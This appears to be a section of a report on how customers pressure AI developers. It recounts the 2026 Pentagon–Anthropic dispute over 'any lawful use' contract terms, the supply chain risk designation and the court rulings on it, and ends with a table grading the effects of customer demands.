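The Pentagon, the most forceful customer of 2026, wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

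Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

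Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company supported every lawful national security use apart from its two exceptions. TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute* reports Anthropic's account that the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". The bank could use the same kind of pass-or-fail rule, though the department applied it to remove safeguards.

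The department based the designation on two separate laws, and two courts have since disagreed about it. In August a federal judge in California found one version was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge replied that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

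On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

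The Pentagon is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do, because it is part of a government. A bank can withdraw only its own business, but the Pentagon could also stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic noted in March that the President had also announced its removal from all federal systems. Anthropic still kept its two limits. The dispute also concerned what a customer may do with a model, whereas a safety framework mainly governs what the developer does.

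Still, ordinary buyers could adopt some of the Pentagon's reasoning. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. A company that runs its factories on a model might likewise object to a framework that lets the developer withdraw the model. Not all advice to buyers and suppliers supports the Pentagon's position, however. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines recommend that model providers specify prohibited uses, with surveillance as one example.

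Other developers may have given way more easily. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from bans on military uses and began to seek defence work. The prospect of government contracts is an obvious explanation, though changing views about national security could also explain the shift.

### Grades for customer pressure

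| What customers asked for, or could ask for | Grade |
|---|---|
| Security certificates and self-assessments from AI developers | Possible effect |
| A promise not to train on business customers' data | Possible effect |
| A published or improved safety framework | Untried |
| A published superintelligence plan | Untried |
| Removal of Anthropic's two limits on military use | No visible effect on the limits |
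| Looser rules on military use at several developers | Possible effect |

The last two rows apply the scale to restrictions on use instead of publication. Most large contracts are confidential, so a bank may already have a clause about its supplier's safety framework that nobody outside the two companies has seen. A buyer who obtains such a clause should also negotiate the right to publish it. Other customers can then ask for the same wording, and the developer can less easily claim that it never agrees to such terms.
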